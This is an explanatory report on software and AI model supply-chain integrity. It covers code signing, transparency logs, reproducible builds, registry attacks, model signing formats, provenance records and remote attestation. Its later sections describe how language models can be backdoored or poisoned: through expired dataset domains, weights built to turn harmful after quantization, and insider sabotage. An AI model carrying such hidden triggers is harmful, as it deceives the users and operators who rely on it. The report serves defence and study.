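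6. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the file, but the logged time shows that the job signed it while the certificate was valid.

With this design, thieves can't steal a long-lived private key from a developer's laptop because none is stored there. Sigstore stresses that maintainers have no keys to manage. But users now depend on three services. The identity provider could issue a token to an impostor, the CA could put the wrong identity in a certificate, and the log could record a false time or hide an entry. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can also get valid signatures. A project can search Rekor for signatures it didn't make, just as a bank can search the certificate logs for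 its own name, but this protection works only if someone checks the log.

Users also need to know which identity to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm whenever the signer's identity changes between releases. Among 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, the rule raised an alarm for 75.8%. Most of these changes were harmless. The certificate also names the branch or tag of the source code, and many projects create a new tag for every release. When the rule ignored branches and tags, the share fell to 13.9%.

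### SolarWinds and 3CX

A signature can correctly identify a file's publisher even if an intruder altered the file before it was signed. In 2020 attackers compromised the build process of SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. The company then signed the altered program with its legitimate certificate, and the program reached 18,000 customers, according to Zeltser.

In 2023 an employee of 3CX, which makes business phone software, ran a tampered installer from another company, Trading Technologies. This gave attackers access to 3CX's systems, and 3CX's signed installer then carried malware to its customers. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the SolarWinds attack to Russian spies and the 3CX attack to North Korean ones.

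A log of file hashes would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the company itself had released the altered file. Sigstore would have signed it too, since the request would have come from the genuine build system. Someone would have had to compare the finished program with its source code to detect the change.

### Provenance and rebuilding

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it includes the repository and exact version of the source code, details of the workflow and how it built the file, and the date the attestation was added to Rekor. Users can check that a release came from the project's usual workflow rather than somebody's laptop, but they still rely on the build service for assurance that nobody interfered with the build.

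An independent rebuild avoids reliance on the original build system. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always give exactly the same file. An outsider can repeat the build on another computer and compare hashes. If the hashes match, an intruder on the original build system can't have changed the file, unless the same tampering also affected the source code or the outsider's tools.

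In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this with thousands of packages, including version 0.2.1 of the Python package tidesurf. Its publication record identified the source code and the workflow, but the rebuilt package differed from the published one. The project had not specified a version of Cython, a tool that generates C code, so the original workflow used Cython 3.2.3 and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated slightly different files. The mismatch was innocent, but a user who compared only the hashes could not have told it from tampering.

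Such mismatches are common. Solarin and colleagues sampled 34,005 packages from four registries and counted a rebuild as a match if it differed only in the packaging or in files that don't run. They had to work out the source version, tools and commands from public information. For packages without provenance, they completed about half of the rebuilds on both PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Of the completed rebuilds, 64.6% matched on PyPI and 52.9% on npm. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall match rate of about 32% for the PyPI sample and 27% for the npm sample. The rate for all packages would be lower, because the sample left out packages with no link to public source code.

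Packages with provenance data were rebuilt successfully more often, but mostly for reasons other than the data itself. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without it, the data raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI. Projects that publish provenance evidently tend to have tidier builds already.

Provenance data can point to the wrong source code. Some workflows change the version number, commit that change, and then publish the package. The provenance records the commit that started the workflow instead of the later commit used to build the package.

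A closer study of 134 packages traced 61% of the causes to different tool versions, files the project's workflow had generated, or changes it had made to the source. Rerunning that workflow rarely helped. Registries could fix much of this by recording the exact tools and steps. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already does so because it builds packages on its own machines.

At present, a matching rebuild is good evidence that a package corresponds to its source, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of an attack. An installer that rejected every mismatch would block many legitimate packages.

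### A general design for logged statements

The Go database logs hashes and Rekor logs signatures. The IETF has designed a more general system, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), for logging any signed statement about a product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

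An issuer, such as a manufacturer or a testing laboratory, signs a statement about an artifact. The statement might be a list of components, a build record or the result of a security scan. The issuer submits it to a transparency service, which checks the signature and whether the statement meets the service's admission rules. The service then adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who later relies on the statement can check the receipt without contacting the service.

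Suppose a laboratory logs a statement that a car's software has a flaw, and the manufacturer later logs a statement that a new version fixes it. Neither can remove its statement unnoticed, and a buyer can read both in order. The logging service must also log its rules for accepting statements, so that auditors can check whether it followed them.

Birkholz and colleagues describe Certificate Transparency as a special case of SCITT, with CAs as issuers and certificates as statements. SCITT avoids the merge delay of the older certificate logs because its services may release a receipt only after registering the statement.

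SCITT also lets an issuer log only the hash of a confidential document. Outsiders can then detect later changes to the document but can't check it for errors. As with certificates, a registered statement can still be false.

Issuers may also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This gives manufacturers a reason to register favourable test results, but it doesn't help users find unfavourable results that nobody submitted.

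The IETF published the architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which sets out how programs communicate with a transparency service, was still a draft in May. The architecture leaves each user to decide which issuers and services to trust. It has no equivalent of the browser vendors, who made certificate logging compulsory.

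### Attacks with stolen accounts

Attackers increasingly use public registries. The number of malicious open-source packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, according to figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, cited by Vanderlee and Carrera.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a component with more than 100 million downloads a week. Both were removed from the registry within three hours, but Google still had to help affected customers in 13 countries.

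The malicious axios releases did not go through trusted publishing, which the project had used for earlier releases. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads from a particular workflow without a stored password or access token. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has offered an optional rule that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier one. According to Santos-Grueiro's analysis, this rule would have blocked both malicious versions.

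snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* makes a similar case for Python. After attackers uploaded malicious releases of a project directly to PyPI, the post argued that users could have noticed if the project had published attestations and their own lists of approved packages had recorded them.

The rule can detect a missing signature only if the project had signed earlier releases. Santos-Grueiro applied it retrospectively to 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen accounts or access tokens. None of the 41 malicious releases in these attacks carried a Sigstore signature. The rule flagged 17 of them, all from the five attacks on projects that had already published evidence.

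That may be because few users check. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence. In most cases, provenance from a repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, since the rule checks what kind of evidence is present, not whose it is.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a widely used npm package, fixed a security hole in an older version and uploaded it by hand, without provenance. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule switched on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of this fix. pnpm warned of a possible takeover, and a user who obeyed the warning would have missed the security fix.

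### Attacks with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes. According to traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of the project's own report, the attacker planted code that TanStack's release workflow later ran. The code used the workflow's identity to upload the packages, and the attacker stole no npm password or access token.

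The malicious releases therefore had valid provenance, according to Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026). The code also spread itself by stealing credentials from computers that installed the packages and using them to republish other projects' packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, with what looked like valid provenance. Grafana Labs' *post incident review for tanstack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes the damage at that company, which the attack reached the same day. Outside investigators found no sign that the attackers had altered the software Grafana Labs supplies to its users.

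An outside researcher reported a suspicious dependency in the packages about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases. The project thinks it was lucky that the malicious code broke the workflow's tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The provenance correctly named TanStack's release workflow as the source of the uploads. But the workflow had skipped its publishing step because the tests had failed. A user who checked only the workflow's name would have accepted the packages.

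The project's report credits people who inspected the packages and does not mention a transparency log. A log could have helped if TanStack had been watching it, because a sudden run of signatures in the project's name when no release had succeeded would have been a clear warning. Similarly, false certificates for jabber.ru were in public logs for months, but nobody was checking for them.

TanStack was not the only such case. In npm security advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted workflows. The pnpm rule would have flagged none of them.

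Attestations can be more useful after an attack. deps.dev cites the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package, as a case where they helped. Two malicious releases came through the project's own workflow, and someone uploaded two later ones with an access token that the project had not revoked. Investigators needed to tell these apart because the project had to repair the workflow in the first case and revoke the token in the second.

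Much of the practical protection now comes from waiting before installing new releases. The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's replay stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them. Dependabot, a widely used tool that proposes software updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. The delay works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. It also holds back urgent security fixes unless users make exceptions for them.

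### Signed packages and verified downloads

Estimates of how many packages are signed vary widely depending on which packages are counted. Among packages that regularly release new versions, Santos-Grueiro found Sigstore-signed provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of a random group. In samples weighted towards active projects, 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release.

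Solarin and colleagues counted every package in each registry, including those that nobody has updated for years, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% had provenance for their latest release, depending on the registry. Both results can be right, since a small number of active projects accounts for much of what people install.

PyPI's use of signatures has grown quickly. In 2024, when attestations were new to PyPI, Sigstore found them on just over 5% of the 360 most downloaded packages. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the year's file uploads. Trusted publishing is a way for projects to log in to upload files, so the 2025 figures don't measure how many packages are signed.

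The number of verified downloads is much harder to establish, because the check happens on users' computers. One indication is that Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects on GitHub that had switched on pnpm's optional rule. Of these, 37.1% exempted at least one release. Even these projects only compare the kinds of evidence the registry reports, without checking that the signature comes from the right developer.

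Go is in a stronger position because its tool checks the log by default for every new public module. The Go team was able to require this for everyone at once because the database computes the hashes itself, so module authors don't have to do anything. Sigstore signatures require each project to cooperate. If npm's or PyPI's installers refused unsigned packages today, they would reject more than 90% of their registry's packages.

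## Signing and logging AI model files

Developers release AI models much as they release software packages, by uploading files to a public host for others to download. Hugging Face, the best-known host, has well over a million models. (A model that people reach only through a company's service gives them no files to check.)

### What a released model contains

A released language model usually has at least three parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training, often billions of them, and take up nearly all the space. The configuration describes the network's structure, which software uses to arrange the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and turns each piece into a number. Some models also come with program code, and some older file formats for weights can contain hidden code that runs when someone loads the file.

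A change to any of these parts can change what the model does. Tampering with weights is especially hard to spot because nobody can read billions of numbers and see what they will do, whereas a programmer may notice something odd in altered source code. Google called models an "uninspectable collection of weights" in the post announcing its model-signing software.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model from a developer called Example Lab. An intruder who breaks into the hosting service could alter the files. An impostor could open an account with a similar name and upload their own model. Someone could also replace the model under the same name without announcing it, so the hospital's next download would differ from its last.

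Example Lab's signature protects the hospital against the intruder and the impostor, as long as the hospital knows whose signature to expect. It protects against replacement of the files by anyone other than Example Lab. If the lab itself replaces the files and signs the new ones, both versions have valid signatures.

Without signatures, users depend on the host's account of what happened to its files. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could have checked this themselves if the developers had signed the models before uploading them.

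### The OpenSSF format

Working through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed a common way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's release in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format in June.

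1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder. It can split large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest. This one signature covers the whole model.
4. If the developer uses Sigstore, the software also records the signature in the public log Rekor and receives an inclusion proof.
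5. The software saves the manifest, the signature and the data needed to check them in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
6. The user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again, and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose Example Lab's model has three files, and someone breaks into the host and changes the tokenizer. The hospital's software would find the following (the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters):

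| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| tokenizer.json | 9c07 | e35a |
| weights.safetensors | 71fd | 71fd |

The second row doesn't match, so the check fails. The intruder could write e35a into the manifest, but then Example Lab's signature would no longer be valid. He could sign the new manifest with his own account, which would give a valid signature from the wrong person, so the software makes the user supply the expected signer's identity. A hospital that copied the identity from the intruder's altered download page would still accept the false model.

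The intruder might also substitute an old tokenizer that Example Lab had released with an earlier model. If Example Lab had signed each file separately, this tokenizer would have a genuine signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says one reason to sign the files together is to prevent users from mixing files that were never meant to work together. In Red Hat's example, deleting config.json from a signed IBM model also makes the check fail.

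The intruder's only remaining option is to put back the complete earlier release with its original signature, perhaps because that release has a known weakness. The files match the signature, so the hospital will notice only if it knows which version it should have received.

### Signing without a public log

The format also lets developers sign with an ordinary key or a certificate from a company's own CA. This suits organisations that already manage keys and needs no public log. The hospital can still detect an altered file.

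However, Example Lab can no longer find signatures it didn't make, such as a thief's signature on an altered model sent only to the hospital. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends logging by default partly because it would expose a rogue insider who released models in the company's name. The manual for Sigstore's software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises developers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

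A forger might not need to steal the key, because the manual's example of signing with an ordinary key uses P-256, a key type that may now be breakable.

Logging does not rule out split views or ensure that every user gets the same model, although Google claims that it does. Example Lab could sign two different versions, log both signatures, and send one version to the hospital and the other to everyone else. Both would pass the check. Somebody who studied the log could find the second signature, but the hospital's software only confirms that the signature it received is there. Go's checksum database gives better protection because it holds a single hash for each version of a module. Rekor's operator could also present a split view of the log itself.

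### How long hashing takes

The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the user's software has to read every byte to check a model. Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of its software. Checking Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model, took 1.8 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors that hashed pieces in parallel, and 11.8 seconds on the same machine without parallel hashing. It took about two minutes on a machine with two virtual processors.

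NVIDIA's catalogue lists a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes. If checking time grows in proportion to file size, checking this version would take about 17 seconds on the large machine and 19 minutes on the small one. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes more than 17 minutes, so a single check after the download adds little time on suitable hardware.

Hashing time matters more to a company that wants to check a model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a fairly small model with 1.6 billion weights. Moving the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model made it up to 269 times faster with the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for, it was 1.1 to 30 times faster.

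Hashing on the GPU also closes a security gap. Normally the main processor checks the file, and the software then copies it to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who can change the data between these two steps can get an altered model past the check. They estimate that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. These estimates conflict, so neither deserves much weight.

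### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest, having signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, which NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows on the catalogue's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA released these files, but not that they match what Meta made.

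To check a model, the user downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service and runs a separate command. The procedure uses no public log. An intruder who controlled the service could replace all three with a matching set of their own. Customers who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change, but new customers would have nothing to compare it with.

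OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each model during upload, in the name of the uploader's account, and logs the signature with Sigstore. Developers don't have to learn anything new. But because the site both vouches for the uploader's identity and makes the signature, an intruder who controlled the site could sign an altered model in Example Lab's name. The false signature would appear in the log, but Example Lab would have to find it there.

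There is much less evidence about Hugging Face. In April 2025 Google said it planned to build signing into hosts' upload processes, and Red Hat listed a connection to Hugging Face as a future possibility. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) still named only Sigstore's software and NVIDIA's catalogue as examples of model signing. It is unclear how many models on Hugging Face have a signature in this format, or whether the main developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and DeepSeek, sign their uploads.

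Checking signatures by default seems further away than signing. Sigstore's developers want frameworks such as PyTorch, which people use to train and run models, to sign a model whenever a developer saves it. Google hopes these frameworks will also check signatures without developers having to change their code. But Sigstore, NVIDIA and Red Hat all publish instructions in which the user has to run the check as a separate step, and none of them names a loading tool that does it automatically.

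One obstacle is that a loading tool can't determine on its own whose signature to expect. The Sigstore project provides default settings for its signing functions but says that checking signatures has no sensible default. A model host could solve this by publishing the expected signer for each model, but users would then have to trust the host to identify the right signer. A tool that refused unsigned models would probably reject most of the models people download today.

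### Claims about how a model was made

The signatures described so far establish only who released a set of files and whether anyone has changed them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes these integrity claims from claims about a model's provenance or its properties, such as a test score. Developers can also sign claims about provenance and properties.

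Most developers describe their models in a model card, a page they write by hand, and many say little about where a model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Only 29.6% had a label naming a base model, the existing model the developer started from. Some of the others may have been trained from scratch and so have no base model. Only 7.1% had a label naming a training dataset, although all models have training data.

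An AI bill of materials is a more structured record that lists a model's datasets, base model, software and settings in a machine-readable form. Developers adapted the idea from similar lists for ordinary software. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI models, but a developer can fill them in incorrectly, just as with a model card. The ALOHA tool creates bills of materials automatically from Hugging Face pages, but it relies on the uploaded model and its description to reflect the real training.

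AIBoMGen and Atlas, two research systems, instead record the training while it happens.

#### AIBoMGen

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that writes the bill of materials, so nobody has to trust the developer to do it. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and records the settings and software environment. It then signs the bill with its own key. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the bill and compare a file with the recorded hash.

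The platform needs no special hardware, but users can't run their own code on it, because code running during training could falsify the record. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, and only for classification (such as sorting images) and regression (predicting a number).

Creating a bill took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was about 3% of the training time in the shortest test (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% in the longest (just under four minutes). All the tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, so they don't show how the system would perform with a large language model trained on thousands of GPUs.

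Users have to trust whoever runs the platform, because an operator, or an intruder who stole the signing key, could sign a false bill. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They leave building a public log to later work, so outsiders cannot yet find a false bill by searching for it.

#### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) assumes that the company running the training computers may be dishonest. It therefore runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software running inside. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX.

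Atlas hashes every input and output of each stage, from data preparation to deployment, and during training it also records changes to the weights and settings. At the end of each stage, it signs the record with a key created inside a protected environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a finished model back through its earlier stages. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor.

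In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, that is, training them further on new data. They acknowledge that support for verifying GPUs is still incomplete, which is a serious limit because developers train large models almost entirely on GPUs. They also leave training spread over many protected machines to future work.

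Atlas replaces trust in the computer's operator with trust in Intel's hardware and the organisations that run the log and check the records. It does not cover physical attacks on the machines, or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by measuring effects such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that researchers have repeatedly found side-channel attacks on Intel's protected environments, and that special hardware makes such systems expensive and hard to move. Their own platform avoids the need for special hardware by not letting the developer run code.

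#### What a dishonest developer could still misstate

Both systems make it hard to lie about which files went into a recorded training run, but they don't verify descriptions of those files. Example Lab could upload scraped medical records and call them licensed data. The hash would identify the dataset exactly, but someone would have to obtain and examine the dataset to expose the lie, which outsiders couldn't do if the data were confidential.

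Example Lab could also hide most of the training. Suppose it trains a model on data it doesn't want to disclose, then submits that model to AIBoMGen as the starting model for a brief run on harmless data. The platform would correctly record the brief run and sign the bill. A careful reader would notice that the starting model had no bill of its own, but a buyer who only checked for a valid signature would miss this. A buyer using Atlas can catch it by requiring a record for every earlier stage, though few models could meet that requirement today.

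### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

Many people never run the files that the original developer released. They use a fine-tuned version, a merge of several models' weights, or a compressed copy that fits on a laptop. None of these versions matches the original manifest, because their weights differ. Users can't tell from the mismatch whether someone improved the model, compressed it or planted something malicious in it.

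Fine-tuning sometimes leaves part of the model untouched. Gan and Ghodsi's method can hash each layer of the network separately, which shows which layers have changed. Some developers also publish their changes as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that software applies to the unchanged base model. The base model's signature remains useful, but the adapter needs its own signature, with a statement of which base model it belongs to. Neither approach helps with compression, which changes nearly all the weights.

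The usual method of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Liu and Tsai studied files in GGUF, a common format for running quantized models on personal computers. They describe such a file, *Q*, as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *T* is the quantization process, *W* the full-precision weights, *θ* the recipe (how many bits each part gets), *C* the calibration data that show which weights matter most, *M* the tokenizer and other parts, and *E* the computing environment. The original developer's signature covers *W*. Usually somebody else makes *Q*, and that person's signature on *Q* wouldn't prove that it came from *W*. A dishonest volunteer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and sign the result just as validly.

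To confirm that *Q* is a genuine copy, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai searched the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026 for the information needed to do this. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded the environment, partly because the format has no field for it.

The environment matters because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, differ in which method they use. During quantization, a difference this small can change the scale that the software uses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

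The zero-out-of-198 result therefore reflects missing records, not files that nobody could reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they worked out the missing rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but the main quantization software does not use that setting by default.

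Accepting near matches would avoid the rounding problem but could let an attacker's changes go undetected. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences, and their statistical test failed to detect a carefully targeted change. They conclude that only an exact match is safe.

#### Linking the copies with signatures

Signed statements could connect a modified copy of a model to its original, for example when a medical software company fine-tunes Example Lab's model and a volunteer then compresses the result for laptops.

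1. Example Lab signs the manifest of its model, which has the overall hash *B*.
2. The company signs a statement that it made model *F* by fine-tuning *B* on a dataset with the hash *D*.
3. The volunteer signs a statement that file *Q* is a compressed copy of *F*, and lists the recipe, the calibration data and the environment.

The hospital starts with *Q*, checks the volunteer's signature, and follows the hashes back to *F* and *B*. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining and places it one level above basic signing in its three-level scheme. The statement for a merged model would name several parents. Sharif has submitted a draft to the IETF for a similar chain that begins with the training data and ends with the model's answers. Vandendriessche and colleagues also want to link their bills of materials automatically, but haven't built this yet.

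Some links are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with *F* and the full list of inputs can repeat the volunteer's compression. Liu and Tsai recommend that the volunteer also supply the calibration file, because the one they tried to recreate did not match. Repeating the company's fine-tuning is much harder, since training involves random choices and depends on the hardware. The hospital would have to trust the company's account of that step or ask for a record from a system like Atlas.

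A chain of signatures also breaks if one person in it doesn't sign. Example Lab can sign its own release, but it can't make thousands of strangers sign theirs.

### A model poisoned before signing

These signatures don't help if the model was already harmful when the developer signed it. Gan and Ghodsi describe one way this can happen. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses from which developers download images or text. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different content from the same address.

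Suppose Example Lab trains on such data, and its model learns to give dangerous advice whenever a certain phrase appears. Unaware of this, Example Lab signs the model. The hospital's check succeeds because the files are exactly those that Example Lab released. The log contains one signature, from the right account. Atlas would record the hash of the poisoned dataset, and AIBoMGen would accept the dataset as long as its format was valid.

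An attacker can also design full-precision weights that behave well until someone compresses them by quantization. An honest volunteer who quantizes them then produces a harmful copy, and anyone who repeats the quantization gets an identical file, so the match doesn't reveal the attack.

Insiders are another risk. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because someone could tamper with it in between. The early signature would expose a change made afterwards, but not sabotage during training. Google acknowledges that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training systems.

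Finding a poisoned model requires testing its behaviour or examining its data, and both may miss a hidden trigger phrase. Signed records help after someone has found the problem. If Example Lab and others had recorded the hashes of their training data, investigators could search for the poisoned dataset, identify every model trained on it, and then use the records to trace the fine-tuned and compressed copies. More than 90% of Hugging Face models name no dataset, so for those investigators would have to ask each developer.

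## Checking a model that runs on someone else's computers

Many people use a model without receiving its files. Suppose the hospital rents access to Example Lab's model from a hosting company, sending questions over the internet and getting text back. Example Lab has signed and logged a manifest with the hash of the model's weights, but the hospital has no copy of them to hash, so it can't tell whether those weights produced the answers.

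The host can save money by answering with a smaller model or a compressed copy while charging for the original. It might also switch models for an innocent reason. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that moves requests to another version when the right one is overloaded. The hospital gets the wrong model either way. To detect a switch, it can rely on hardware that reports which software is running or test the answers statistically.

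### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a service for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Apple designed it so that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can read the data. The user's device checks each server before sending it anything.

1. Apple enters each release of its server software in an append-only log. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple also promises to publish the software image of every production build, so that outsiders can study it.
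2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loads. The hardware signs the measurement and the server's public encryption key with a key of its own. This signed statement is an attestation, and checking it from a distance is called remote attestation.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement among the releases in the log.
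4. The phone encrypts the request with a new key. It then encrypts that key so that only servers with a logged measurement can recover it, according to Apple's text as reproduced on ComputerBase.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.

Suppose an intruder installs a version of the software that saves a copy of every request. The altered software has a different measurement, which the phone doesn't find in the log, so the phone never sends a request that this server can read. If Apple itself logged the altered version, phones would accept it. But researchers could find the change in the published image, and Apple couldn't remove the log entry unnoticed.

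### What the user still has to trust

The phone relies on the chip maker to protect its hardware signing keys, because anyone who obtains one can falsely attest that a server is running particular software. It also relies on the log's operator not to show different users different versions of the log. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple makes the phone, the server's chip and the software, so a user who distrusts Apple gains less from the attestation than one who fears an intruder.

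Somebody competent also has to examine the published images, because a matching measurement, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the software is harmless.

The hospital mainly needs to know whether the measurement covers the weights. Apple promises that its attestation includes all the code on the server, but weights are data. A host could run the published program unchanged but load a cheaper model into it. The hospital can rule this out only if the measured image contains the weights, or if the measured program compares their hash with a fixed value before loading them. Example Lab's signed manifest could supply that value. The hospital could then trace the evidence from the chip's signature to the program and then to the weights.

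Hosts have to adopt the hardware, open their software to inspection and agree on a way to distribute model hashes, which is a larger obstacle than the loss of speed. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with and without its protected mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the output from 971 to 943 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%.

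### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta uses a similar design, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone checks the server's measurement against a log kept by another company. Cloudflare keeps this log, and according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), it records the software images and hashes of the prompts Meta gives the model. Logging the prompts is useful because hidden instructions can change a model's answers as much as new code can.

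Meta also hides the user's internet address by sending requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, this is meant to keep an attacker from singling out one user, so that the attacker has to try to compromise the whole system. That makes a targeted attack riskier, because an altered server would have to handle connections from many people's phones.

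Unlike Apple, Meta depends on another company's protected hardware, AMD's SEV-SNP. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports two weaknesses in how the phone checked that hardware. An attacker could have used a server with old AMD firmware, from which researchers had already extracted keys, and the phone would have accepted it as up to date. Meta now makes the phone compare the firmware version with data signed by AMD. The attestation also contained no timestamp or random value from the phone, so the phone couldn't distinguish a new attestation from an old one.

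Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and also uses remote attestation.

All three companies built these services to keep users' data private. A WhatsApp user who wants messages summarised hasn't paid for a particular model, so proof of which weights produced the summary matters less to that user than to the hospital. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* therefore stresses that no unauthorised person can change the code.

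### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers broke the protected environments of the main chip makers several times in 2025 and 2026. Some of the attacks require physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers presented one of these, TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record encrypted data. The attacker then builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their likely contents. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, describes the attack as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

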